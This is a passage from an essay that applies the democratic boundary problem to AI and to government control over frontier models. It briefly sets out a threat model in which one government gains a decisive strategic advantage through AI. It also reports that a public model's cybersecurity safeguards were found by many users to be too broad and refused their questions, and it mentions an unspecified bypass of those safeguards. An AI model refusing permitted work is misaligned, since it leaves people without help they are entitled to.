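# Background conditions that made arbitrary democratic boundaries tolerable

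## Why democratic borders are arbitrary and what made them bearable

Democracy means rule by the people, so every democracy has to settle who the people are. Political theorists call the set of people entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions its demos. In a modern state the demos is, roughly, the adult citizenry. As Beckman pointed out in *The Boundaries of Democracy* (2023), nearly every state requires citizenship to vote in national elections, though some citizens, such as children and in many places prisoners, still cannot vote. Most people get their citizenship by being born inside a border or to parents who were already citizens, and the borders come from wars, dynastic marriages, colonial surveys and treaties. Hardly anyone voted on these borders, and centuries of democratic thought have produced no agreed rule for drawing better ones. The difficulty, known as the boundary problem,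 is that a people cannot choose its own membership democratically unless some earlier people exists to do the choosing.

For much of the history of modern democracy, this gap in the theory did limited damage. A Dane had no vote in Portugal, but this seldom mattered to her. Governments' decisions mostly affected people within their own borders, there were many governments, people could leave, and no government could overpower all the others. These conditions depended on power and distance, and technology can change them. Artificial intelligence may do so, particularly if one government directs the development of the most capable AI systems and then controls them.

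### Who votes on who votes?

If a group wants to settle its membership by a vote, somebody must first decide who may vote. A second vote to decide that would need its own electorate, and so on without end. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, cites work on this regress going back to a 1983 essay by Frederick Whelan, and concludes that a bounded democracy "cannot be democratic all the way down". Even if such votes are easy to hold, majority rule yields an answer only once somebody has specified whose votes to count, and different sets of people can give different answers, each valid by the standard of its own set.

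Whether the north-east of Ireland should belong to the United Kingdom or to an independent Irish state depended on which area's voters were counted. In the general election of December 1918, voters across the United Kingdom returned a coalition that rejected an Irish republic. In Ireland, Sinn Féin, the party that wanted one, won 73 of the 105 seats. In the six north-eastern counties, unionists, who wished to stay in the United Kingdom, outnumbered nationalists by about two to one, but nationalists had a narrow majority in two of those counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone. Counting votes cannot establish which of these areas should decide the question.

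The British Parliament created Northern Ireland from six counties in an Act of 1920. In 1973 the British government held a poll there on the border. Most nationalists, who disputed that Northern Ireland alone should be the electorate, boycotted it. Nearly 99 percent of those who voted chose the United Kingdom, on a turnout of under 60 percent. The Belfast Agreement of 1998 won majorities in simultaneous referendums north and south of the border, and it makes Irish unity conditional on consent in both parts. This gives the border an unusually democratic basis, but votes are still counted separately on each side of the line that Parliament drew in 1920.

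Miller reads Robert Dahl, the American political scientist, as one of those who thought by 1970 that the problem had no philosophical solution. People who agree tend to respond in one of two ways. Conservatives keep existing states, because redrawing their boundaries would replace one arbitrary line with another. Radicals hold every boundary permanently open to challenge from the people it excludes. Miller rejects both responses. He argues that redrawing boundaries has benefited democracy in the past, typically where the old ones enclosed populations that could not live as one people. He also argues that a democracy whose membership is always in dispute may never be stable enough to make coherent decisions over time.

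### Two rules for inclusion

Most attempts to solve the problem rely on one of two principles. One of them, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Dahl supplied its classic wording, also in 1970, and its appeal rests on cases that nearly everybody finds troubling. Before women had the vote, parliaments made laws that shaped their lives. A government that builds a nuclear power station just inside its border puts people on the other side at risk, and they have no vote on it either.

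The main objection to the all-affected principle is that having interests at stake in a decision does not by itself entitle someone to take part in making it. Miller points to job candidates, who have more at stake than anyone on the selection committee but whom nobody would put on it. The same goes for employees of firms that bid for a government contract. These people can rightly demand fair consideration of their interests, but not a vote. The principle is also hard to apply. Each decision affects a different set of people, so a strict application would require a new demos every time, a point Miller credits to Whelan and Sarah Song. The set grows very quickly if "affected" also includes everyone whom a rejected option would have touched. But Robert Goodin observes that neighbours' interests tend to interlock, which explains why a territorial electorate can serve as a rough substitute for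 the set of people affected.

The objection succeeds against the principle as a general rule for allocating votes, but it is a weaker justification for a government that wants to ignore foreigners. A selection committee has a duty to be impartial, and a candidate with a grievance can often appeal. But national politicians answer to their own voters, so anyone who says that outsiders deserve consideration without a vote still has to explain what would make those politicians consider them.

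The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say to everyone bound by an authority's rules. The argument for it starts from personal autonomy. People who live under many coercively enforced laws risk being dominated, and a voice and a vote give them some protection. Beckman defends a version that includes anyone subject to a system of rules that claims authority to regulate conduct, so it applies to the International Chess Federation and the local scout club as well as to Sweden. On this view, merely being affected by a decision gives nobody a claim to take part in making it.

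The principle's chief weakness is that it assumes an authority that already has a territory and an agenda. It can establish that the residents of Tyrone, living under British law, should have a vote in British elections, but not whether British law should apply there. Miller makes this objection in general terms, and it is hard to see how to answer it using the principle alone.

Goodin raises a different objection, that the principle is much broader than it looks. States now criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever in the world they occur, so nearly everybody is formally subject to the laws of several foreign states and could claim a vote in each. Miller replies that few non-Americans knew, before reading Goodin, that the US government could charge them with such offences. A liability that someone never notices does not shape her life in the way that makes subjection matter. Where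 governments do overreach, Miller says they should stop making such laws and arrange cross-border policing by mutual agreement.

### Domain, constituency and scope

That remedy changes where the laws apply without changing the electorate, and it is an instance of Miller's own proposal. He thinks the literature wrongly treats the boundary problem as a question about membership only, when it involves three variables: the domain (where, and to whom, decisions apply), the constituency (who is entitled to make them) and the scope (which issues they may decide). Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection inside the city but has no power over health services, and nobody need think this undemocratic. Ideally, the three match, so that a body of people makes decisions that apply in the area they alone inhabit, on matters that are properly theirs.

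When constituency, domain and scope no longer match, changing any one of them can restore the match. In the power station case, the two governments could enlarge the constituency by giving the people across the border a vote on the site. They could alter the domain, say by merging the two border regions into one unit with its own assembly, or by dividing a territory differently. Or they could narrow the scope of national decisions by leaving the siting of reactors near the border to a treaty body.

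Enlarging the constituency is often the weakest remedy, though it seems the obvious one. Miller insists that anyone who proposes it must examine how the decision is made and what effect the newcomers' votes would have. If two million people from across the border join an electorate of fifty million that solidly favours the nuclear plant, they gain a vote but the plant is still built. The old majority may even harden its position when the newcomers challenge it. A treaty that keeps reactors fifty kilometres from the border would protect them better, even without giving them a vote.

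Domain and scope together make up a state's reach, meaning how far and over which matters its decisions take effect. A main implication of Miller's scheme is that reach and membership are substitutes, because an electorate with oddly drawn boundaries does less harm to outsiders if its government can do less to them.

Miller himself suggests drawing boundaries around units whose members would have a roughly equal chance of influence and enough solidarity that losers comply and winners hold back. A stable body that decides many issues over time does well by this test, because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A body in which the same majority always wins does badly, and Miller sees this as a democratic case for a new boundary. Existing states often pass the test, though he concedes that they got their precise shapes more or less by accident.

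### What "arbitrary" can mean

Whether Miller's concession undermines his position depends on what "arbitrary" means. In a chapter on whether the arbitrariness of state borders matters, Beckman distinguishes contingency, moral arbitrariness and injustice. A border is contingent if it could easily have run elsewhere. It is morally arbitrary if the side a person was born on has no bearing on what she deserves or how much her interests count. It is unjust if there is no good reason to keep it, or if it rests on a wrong that nobody has put right.

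A border can be a historical accident and still be justified. The line between the United States and Canada follows the 49th parallel for a long way because nineteenth-century negotiators found a parallel convenient, and a child in Saskatchewan is worth no more or less than one in North Dakota. Yet there may be excellent reasons to leave the line alone, since a working democracy has grown up on each side of it. Miller holds that accident explains the shape of most existing states, and that their justification comes from what the people inside can now do together as equals. A border can also be deliberate and unjustified, as when a government draws it carefully to keep a minority out of power.

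Democratic boundaries, then, are arbitrary in the first two senses. History put them where they are, and they do not track whose interests count. Whether a given border is also unjustified depends partly on how much it harms the people on the wrong side of it.

### How an arbitrary boundary can be tolerable

Those people are of two kinds. Outsiders are affected or bound by a state's decisions but belong to another demos or to none. Dissenting insiders have votes but keep losing, like the nationalists of Northern Ireland during the half-century in which unionists won every election to its parliament. A boundary is tolerable, as the word is used here, when it remains arbitrary but does only limited harm to both groups. It can still be unfair and leave people with a real grievance, but it does not expose them to unlimited harm, with nowhere to go and nobody to check the government responsible.

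Four conditions helped limit the harm from arbitrary democratic borders. Governments had limited reach, so most of their decisions took effect on their own territory and among their own voters. Many states existed side by side, so no single error about membership or policy affected everyone. People could leave one state's territory and live under another's authority. There was also a balance of power, in which no state could impose its will on all the others together.

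No single author makes the argument that these four conditions together made arbitrary boundaries tolerable. It combines separate literatures on democratic inclusion, the states system, migration and international relations, which mostly do not cite one another on this point. The conditions also did not hold for everyone. An Indian under British rule in 1900 was subject to a Parliament he could not vote for, and after 1961 a wall blocked East Germans from leaving. Such cases can help test whether boundaries became less tolerable where a condition was missing.

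### Whose values would an AI serve?

The boundary problem also arises, in a purer form, in a proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, should be built to do. Telling such a system exactly what to value looks dangerous, because its makers would probably get something wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested in 2004 that they should instead specify a procedure, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would start from a set of actual people and work out what each of them would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act where those idealized wishes agree and hold back where they diverge.

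The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who examined the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term extrapolation base for the people whose idealized values such an AI works out and serves. Somebody has to choose the base before the procedure can begin. The procedure can't settle the matter by asking what idealized people would say about who belongs in the base, because the AI would first need to know whose idealized selves to consult. This is the same regress that arises when people vote on who gets to vote, and greater intelligence does not stop it.

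Yudkowsky's proposal included all of humanity. A government that paid for the system might prefer to include only its own citizens, since it answers to its voters and spends their taxes, and its electoral roll already lists them. In Miller's terms, the constituency would then be one nation, while the domain would be wherever the AI acted and the scope whatever it acted on.

It is unclear how much foreigners would lose by this. If the idealized values of Americans, Chinese or Belgians included a great deal of concern for everyone else, a national base might produce much the same result as a global one. That is plausible if reflection brings moral views together, but not if idealized nationalists would still be nationalists, only better informed. Nobody can check this at present, and nobody knows how to build such a system. A real government would more likely train its AI on written instructions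 and official priorities. It would still have to decide whose interests to put first in those instructions, and the regress would remain.

### How close any government is

A badly chosen base would matter enormously if the AI gave its owner what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. It would matter little if the AI were weak or if other states had equally capable ones. The route to such an advantage that bears most clearly on democratic boundaries is a national AI project, an effort directed by one government to build and control the most capable AI systems.

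In the United States, the nearest candidate is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by order in November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and includes American "technological dominance" among its aims. It directs the Energy Department, which runs the mission, to build a secure platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data, train foundation models for particular scientific fields, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. Officials must vet outside users, and classification and export control rules apply. The first year's cohort had reached 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance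 Super Intelligence* (2026).

The comparison with the Manhattan Project describes the Mission's ambition more than what it has now. The government directs the work and has a good deal of control over the platform, but the models in the order are tools for fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, rather than frontier models. The Mission relies on companies for much else. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, and industry partners have pledged another $2.5 billion in contributions, including computing power and access to models. That companies are contributing this access suggests the government doesn't own the best models. Darío Gil, who directs the Mission, said that funding limits its impact. Both chambers of Congress had turned down a White House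 request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

The federal government's other recent moves leave frontier AI systems in private hands. Newsday reported that a June 2026 order lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. The companies keep their models and police themselves. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

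The accord's name is easy to misread because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same things as the old one, so an American official who speaks of Super Intelligence in late 2026 may mean a chatbot.

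The same caution applies to the Super Intelligence Force, whose name suggests the headquarters of a national project. Trump announced it on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will coordinate federal policy and will not operate as a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. A Justice Department task force followed in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its work as coordinating law enforcement and protecting American technology from misuse, including foreign misuse.

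The United States therefore has no national AI project in the full sense. It has a state-run scientific platform, limited influence over the leading AI companies that depends on their voluntary cooperation, and an intelligence chief with orders to keep the country ahead. A later administration could build a national project from these pieces, but it would still have to take the large step of directing and controlling the leading companies' systems. These facts do not establish how far Beijing directs the work of Chinese firms.

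American officials have been fairly plain about whom such systems should serve. The Genesis order promises to harness the computing revolution "for the benefit of our Nation". Trump gave the new Force the task of protecting the interests and improving the lives of all Americans. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would let the government deal with AI's dangers on behalf of the American people. These are policy statements that fall far short of defining an extrapolation base, and any elected government would probably say much the same. Still, the constituency they name is the one that national borders had already set.

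## How limited reach kept an arbitrary electorate's effects at home

An electorate whose borders are accidents of history does outsiders little harm if its decisions rarely affect them. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin explains why this may once have been normal. He argues that it no longer is, and that people far away now have a claim to vote. Even readers who reject that conclusion can learn from his account of the past what a territorial electorate was good for.

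### Why neighbours voted together

Where a person lives mostly determines where she can vote, although states make exceptions by excluding resident foreigners and letting citizens abroad vote. Goodin thinks nearness was once a respectable reason for this. People who live near one another tend to interact more often, over a wider range of matters, more deeply and with more certainty than people who live far apart, and interactions with these features usually have larger consequences for the people involved. Someone may see her neighbour every day without ever having a serious conversation with him, and have frequent, deep dealings with a grown son overseas, but the generalisation holds often enough to matter.

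Goodin draws two arguments from this. The first is that when two people's actions matter a good deal to each other, both can do better by taking account of each other's preferences, and one way to do so is to share votes over enforceable rules. The second borrows from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms hire staff because constantly bargaining for each task on the market is expensive. Neighbours who keep having the same disputes likewise save trouble by adopting standing rules. This second argument shows only that they should live under one authority, so to justify giving them a vote, Goodin adds the separate premise that people should have a say in the rules that govern them.

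In both arguments, nearness matters only because of what usually comes with it, so neither gives a reason to keep distant people out. On this view, a local electorate treats outsiders acceptably only as long as its decisions have little effect on them, and whether their effect is small is a question of fact.

Goodin imagines an ideal case in which natural barriers stop anyone from dealing closely with people more than a thousand miles away, and no government's actions affect people beyond those barriers. His suggested example is Japan just before 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships to demand that it open its ports. Nearness, the all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle would all have given the vote to the same people, those living in Japan, if it had been a democracy (Goodin notes that it was not). He concedes in a footnote that even this case is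 imperfect, because Japan's decision to shut itself off probably affected the foreigners it shut out.

A treaty of 1858 placed Americans in Japan under American consular courts and restricted the tariffs that Japan could charge. Beckman lists Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire among the countries where Western states set up such jurisdictions without granting anything similar in return. Within five years of Perry's arrival, decisions made in Washington were shaping Japanese trade and justice. Neither country's electorate had changed, but steamships and guns had extended the American government's reach.

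Goodin doubts that the closed world was ever the general rule. He mentions the empires of antiquity, the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, Vikings who governed scattered settlements by shared customs, and the telegraph cable that linked the financial centres on both sides of the Atlantic from 1866. But he also cites Russell Hardin's description of an eleventh-century parish near Paris, where about eighty people produced virtually everything that a villager consumed. Far more people must have lived like the villager than like the Vikings. So it seems that reach was limited for most people most of the time, and that those whom a stronger state chose to rule or exploit were a very large exception.

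### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a country has 4 percent of the world's people, roughly the American share, and the effects of all its government's decisions could be added up. If 95 percent of these effects fall at home, outsiders bear 5 percent. If the electorate stays the same but the effects spread evenly over humanity, outsiders bear 96 percent.

No real state comes close to spreading its effects evenly over the world. In the first case, the government's activity affects an average citizen about 456 times as much as an average foreigner. But outsiders' share rises quickly even if only some decisions have effects worldwide. If a tenth of the government's activity, measured by its effects, spread evenly over the world while the rest stayed as concentrated as before, outsiders' share would rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

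The calculation doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, such as a vaccine from a bomb. It also averages over everyone abroad, so a government could destroy one foreign town without changing the total much. People abroad may therefore find a small share of a government's effects intolerable or welcome a large one. The calculation does show that an electorate can become much less representative of the people it affects without any change to the electoral roll or the border.

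Goodin's remedy keeps national electorates for national business, because he accepts that nearness is still a fair guide on many matters. He would add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, and give a vote in it to everyone whom a state affects or binds across its border. Each person would have one vote for representatives, not a vote weighted by her stake in each issue. Goodin thinks this is fair only if the new tier handles enough different matters for people's stakes to balance out. The states with the longest reach would have to give up some of it, and he doesn't explain why their voters would agree, though he opens the chapter by observing that people who have the vote have usually resisted sharing it.

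### Laws written for foreigners

Beckman's argument for territorial electorates also depends on limited reach, in his case the reach of a state's authority. He defines the demos as the people subject to that authority, which is known as the all-subjected principle. He argues that a state's authority currently stops at its border, so those people are its residents. He grants that this is "only a contingent factual claim that may at some point prove false". If a state's authority extended further, the principle would require its demos to extend too.

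Goodin thinks it already does, because states now write criminal laws for foreigners abroad. Since before the laws on terrorism, states have claimed the right to prosecute pirates of any nationality and anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency. Goodin would give these foreigners a vote on at least the laws meant to bind them.

Beckman replies that a state can write a law for the whole world without having authority over the whole world. Some of these laws are narrower than they sound. Universal jurisdiction over piracy covers only international waters, and Sweden, which criminalises sex with a child wherever it happens, prosecutes only if the suspect is present in Sweden. More importantly, a legal claim against someone abroad takes effect only if the legal system where she lives accepts it. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London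 on a Spanish warrant for crimes he had committed in office. Although Spain claimed jurisdiction over him, Britain had authority over him. British courts decided whether the warrant was valid, and the British government eventually released him on grounds of health.

Miller replied to Goodin that states should withdraw such laws and police crime across borders by mutual agreement, with an exception for self-defence, such as stopping an imminent terrorist attack. His remedy looks better than Goodin's here. A Pakistani who worries about prosecution under an American statute would gain almost nothing from one vote among hundreds of millions on its wording, but she would gain a lot if the United States had to go through Pakistani courts. The exception is the weak point, because governments decide for themselves what counts as self-defence and can define it broadly. Both remedies also depend on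 the consent of the state that has overreached.

### Sanctions and acid rain

Governments can reach foreigners without any claim to authority over them. American courts have developed the effects doctrine, which lets the United States regulate conduct abroad that has effects inside its territory. The government also punishes foreign companies for trading with countries under American sanctions. In the best-known case, the French bank BNP Paribas paid a penalty for violating American sanctions against Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Beckman puts the penalty at 10 billion dollars, while the US Justice Department's figure was just under 9 billion.

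Beckman denies that the bank was subject to American authority. The bank had strong business reasons to pay, since the United States could have frozen its American assets or shut it out of the American market, but pressure to conform is different from a duty to obey. As evidence, he notes that in 1996 the European Union made it illegal for European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, barred its courts from giving effect to American judgments under them, and let companies recover their losses. Canada took similar measures.

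This is persuasive as a point of law, but the events of 2018 suggest that it can matter little in practice. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that year, the European Union updated its blocking law to cover them. Although the European Union's legal authority remained intact, the French oil company Total did what Washington wanted and gave up its large gas project in Iran, because it needed access to American finance. Whether a boundary is tolerable depends on what happens to the people outside it, and effective pressure can be as bad for them as legal authority.

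A much weaker state can do something similar. Eritrea levies a 2 percent income tax on its citizens abroad and collects it through its embassies. If people don't pay, the embassies can refuse to renew their passports or help them with an inheritance. Canada ordered the Eritrean consulate in Toronto to stop collecting the tax, and the Swedish parliament declared it illegal. Both Eritrea and the United States reach people and institutions abroad mainly through what they can withhold. Eritrea has no power over Canada, but it can reach an Eritrean in Toronto who needs a passport, and the United States can reach nearly any large bank because nearly all of them need dollars.

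Pollution crosses borders without anyone intending it to. From the 1960s, Scandinavian scientists traced the acid that was killing fish in Norwegian and Swedish lakes to sulphur from power stations abroad, many of them in Britain. British consumers got the electricity, and tall chimneys kept much of the smoke out of British towns, while the Norwegians affected had no vote in Britain. European governments agreed a convention on the problem in 1979. A 1985 protocol committed its signatories to cutting sulphur by 30 percent, but Britain declined to sign it. Emissions eventually fell a long way, under later agreements and as coal use declined.

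The Norwegians' case supports the claim that boundaries become less tolerable as an electorate's reach grows, since they suffered serious harm for decades and had no direct means of stopping it. It also shows that such harm need not be disastrous. Sulphur did limited and partly reversible damage, Norway was a rich state that could negotiate, and the British government had other reasons to want good relations with its neighbours. These mitigating circumstances came from outside the electorate, and another case might lack them.

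### Reach inward

A state also has reach over its own members, which matters most to those who dissent. Goodin insists that, as a matter of principle, democratic government should be limited, with a private sphere that majorities may not enter. For most of history, governments have also faced a practical limit, because they could not find out what most people were doing or make them stop.

In a 1984 essay, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Roman emperor had plenty of despotic power but little infrastructural power. He could have a man in front of him executed, but he could not find out what every ploughman in the empire earned and take a fifth of it. The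 leaders of a modern democracy have less despotic power, because elections and courts constrain them, but they can tax wages nearly everywhere in the country.

In Mann's distinction, votes and constitutions mainly restrain despotic power. Permanent minorities have also been protected because election winners could enforce only some of what they enacted. Drinkers in the United States decisively lost the vote over Prohibition, but a great many kept drinking. When the ban on alcohol sales began in 1920, the federal government had about 1,500 agents to enforce it on more than 100 million people.

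Weak enforcement does not reliably protect minorities, however. For most of a century after the 1870s, Black citizens in the American South had a constitutional right to vote that the federal government did not enforce, and state officials and white neighbours kept them from using it. A state with little infrastructural power leaves dissenters alone, but it also fails to protect them from anyone else who wants to hurt them. Limited reach therefore protects a losing minority best where the main threat to it is the state itself.

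Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers for a population of about 16 million. People had to open the letters, listen to the calls and write the reports. AI systems can now transcribe, translate, read and summarise at very low cost, and this was the work that needed most of the staff. A government must still get hold of the data and act on what it finds, but monitoring each additional person becomes much cheaper.

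Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows governments trying to use this capacity, but shows less about how well it works. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, in order to cancel their visas. The next month Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American deportation agency, agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it select people for deportation and track who leaves. The first people affected by this new reach within the border were therefore those who live under American law but have no American vote.

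Whether it extends to citizens was part of a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic reportedly refused to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, while its forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms.

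The dispute shows that AI companies' contract terms are one remaining practical limit on government surveillance, though it does not establish that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans. The Stasi needed thousands of clerks and informers, any of whom could be slow, sloppy or unwilling. A government that buys its surveillance capacity from a few AI companies depends instead on the terms of a few contracts, and if one company refuses, the government can look for another. Even this limit is doubtful in China, where, according to Segal, there is little question that the Communist Party is in command of the relationship between the state and technology firms.

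### Reach without conquest

AI also extends reach outward, and the most ordinary way is commercial. A developer decides what its model will help with and what it will refuse, and these rules apply wherever people use the model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that restrict cybersecurity work, among other things, and Anthropic reported that many users found them too broad. Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards, and Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* describes its permitted users as selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers.

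Hospital network engineers in Nairobi and Ohio who ask Fable 5 the same forbidden question get the same refusal. Neither elected Anthropic, but the engineer in Ohio votes for a Congress that could regulate the company, while the Kenyan parliament can at most regulate what it sells in Kenya. Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so many people are probably in the Kenyan engineer's position.

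Such rules are a private company's product policy, which is not the same as a state's reach, but in June 2026 the American government removed much of that difference. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on the afternoon of June 12 to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security in the letter but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

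Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. It asked Amazon Web Services, which sold access to them through its cloud, to do the same in all regions. Anthropic's other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and other hardware.

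The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The shutdown had lasted less than three weeks. The French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that the "kill switch" threatened work in mathematics and the advanced sciences. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), Anthropic agreed, in return for the lifting of the controls, to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity to federal officials, and coordinate with the government on safety protocols, standards and release procedures for all its current and future models. If this account is right, the conditions matter more than the shutdown did, because they give American officials continuing influence over a product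 people use worldwide.

Chips provide similar leverage. In 2025 the United States required the American company Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and later reversed the decision. American rules also cover some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15 percent. Countries that try to build their own models often remain exposed to American controls. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robotics and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Even if a Japanese government owned the models and the data, it could still need Washington's permission to replace the hardware.

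American officials have at least considered attaching political conditions to cooperation on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure those supply chains. In the draft, officials told recipients that they could not take part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was an AI organisation that China had launched in July, but the draft didn't name China, and Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a purely European or Asian project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

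This dependence has limits, so the current reach of the United States through AI is considerable but well short of control. During the June shutdown, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and models from its competitors. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of near-frontier models, and others can cheaply download these weights and keep them. The dependence is also partly mutual, because American AI companies need lithography machines, memory chips and other supplies from Europe, Japan and South Korea. A government that cuts others off also damages its own companies' sales and reputation.

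### When outsiders become subjects

Most of the outsiders in these cases are merely affected. In Beckman's example, a state raises its labour safety standards and foreign customers pay more for its exports, but it would be odd to conclude that those customers have come under the state's authority. At first sight, a mathematician in Lyon who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 seems to have been in a similar position. The American government ordered an American company to stop serving her, but it did not order her to do anything, and she could turn to another model.

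By contrast, an Anthropic employee in San Francisco with an Indian passport lived and worked under American law, had no vote in American elections, and lost access to a model she may have helped build. On both Beckman's and Miller's accounts, she was already subject to American authority before the directive. A foreign manufacturer whose equipment falls under American export rules is a harder case, because the United States claims to regulate what it may sell and to whom, which goes beyond merely affecting it. Beckman would say the manufacturer is subject to American authority only if its own country's legal system allows that claim to take effect.

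The mathematician's position could change without any new law that applied to her. Miller's test is whether a government's rules actually shape her life. Suppose that French hospitals, tax offices and schools came to depend on American models with no adequate substitute, and that the American government could switch those models off or set the terms of their use. French institutions would then have to satisfy American officials, much as BNP Paribas had to satisfy American regulators. This begins to look like subjection on Miller's test, but not on Beckman's, because France would retain its exclusive legal authority.

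The disagreement exposes a gap in Beckman's account that matters more for AI than it did for sanctions. He relies on each state's power to block foreign legal claims on its own soil, which is effective against a court judgment or a tax demand. But cutting off France's access to an AI service involves no legal claim on French soil. Even if the French parliament voted unanimously to declare the American directive void in France, a data centre in Virginia would still not process requests from Lyon.

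## What the existence of many states provided

When the American government cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, a French minister objected on behalf of French scientists. He could not reverse the directive, but those scientists had a government whose job was to speak up for them. That government could also decide how much its universities should rely on American models, and other countries could see how that decision turned out. None of this would be possible in a world with only one state.

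The existence of many separate states gave nearly everyone a government responsible for them. It also limited the harm from most bad decisions to one country, and it let people try different ways of living and compare the results. Some of these benefits could be lost while others remain. For example, every state could survive the spread of AI and keep looking after its own citizens, while the laws and habits of different countries grew so alike that there was little left to compare.

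### A government for each person

Most people think they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. In the 1988 essay *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin points out that a government may also do things to its citizens that it may not do to foreigners living abroad, such as conscripting them, taxing their incomes and polluting their air. It owes its citizens more help but, in some respects, less protection from harm.

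This would make sense if a country were a club whose members accepted burdens in return for benefits. Goodin rejects that picture because such a club would have to admit foreign workers who contribute for decades, and could expel people who, because of disabilities from birth, will always receive more than they contribute. In fact, many countries refuse those workers full membership, and hardly anyone thinks countries should expel disabled people.

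Goodin argues that everyone has duties to everyone else, and that people carry them out better by dividing the work. If hundreds of bathers swim out to rescue one drowning man, they get in one another's way and more may drown, so it makes sense to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with a small share of every doctor's time. In what Goodin calls the assigned responsibility model, borders similarly match each person to a state with special responsibility for her. A lifeguard's duty comes from her appointment, whatever the reasons for choosing her. A state can likewise have real duties to its citizens even though, as Goodin accepts, historical accident usually decided who its citizens are.

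John Rawls, the American political philosopher, defended borders in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) by comparing a people's territory to property, which tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for it and bears the loss from neglecting it. A government is that agent for its territory. Rawls therefore held that the role of boundaries can be justified even if their history is arbitrary, and that without a world state there must be boundaries of some kind.

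Rawls and Goodin disagreed about what rich countries owe poor ones. Rawls thought that well-ordered peoples must help struggling societies only until those societies can run decent institutions. Goodin thinks that if some states have many people to look after and few resources, the assignment is faulty and somebody should correct it. He concludes that in the present world it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to put compatriots first. A hospital has managers who can move patients between doctors, but no comparable body can move people or money between states. Goodin's hospital analogy therefore justifies a better-run system of borders more than the existing one.

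### When the assigned state fails

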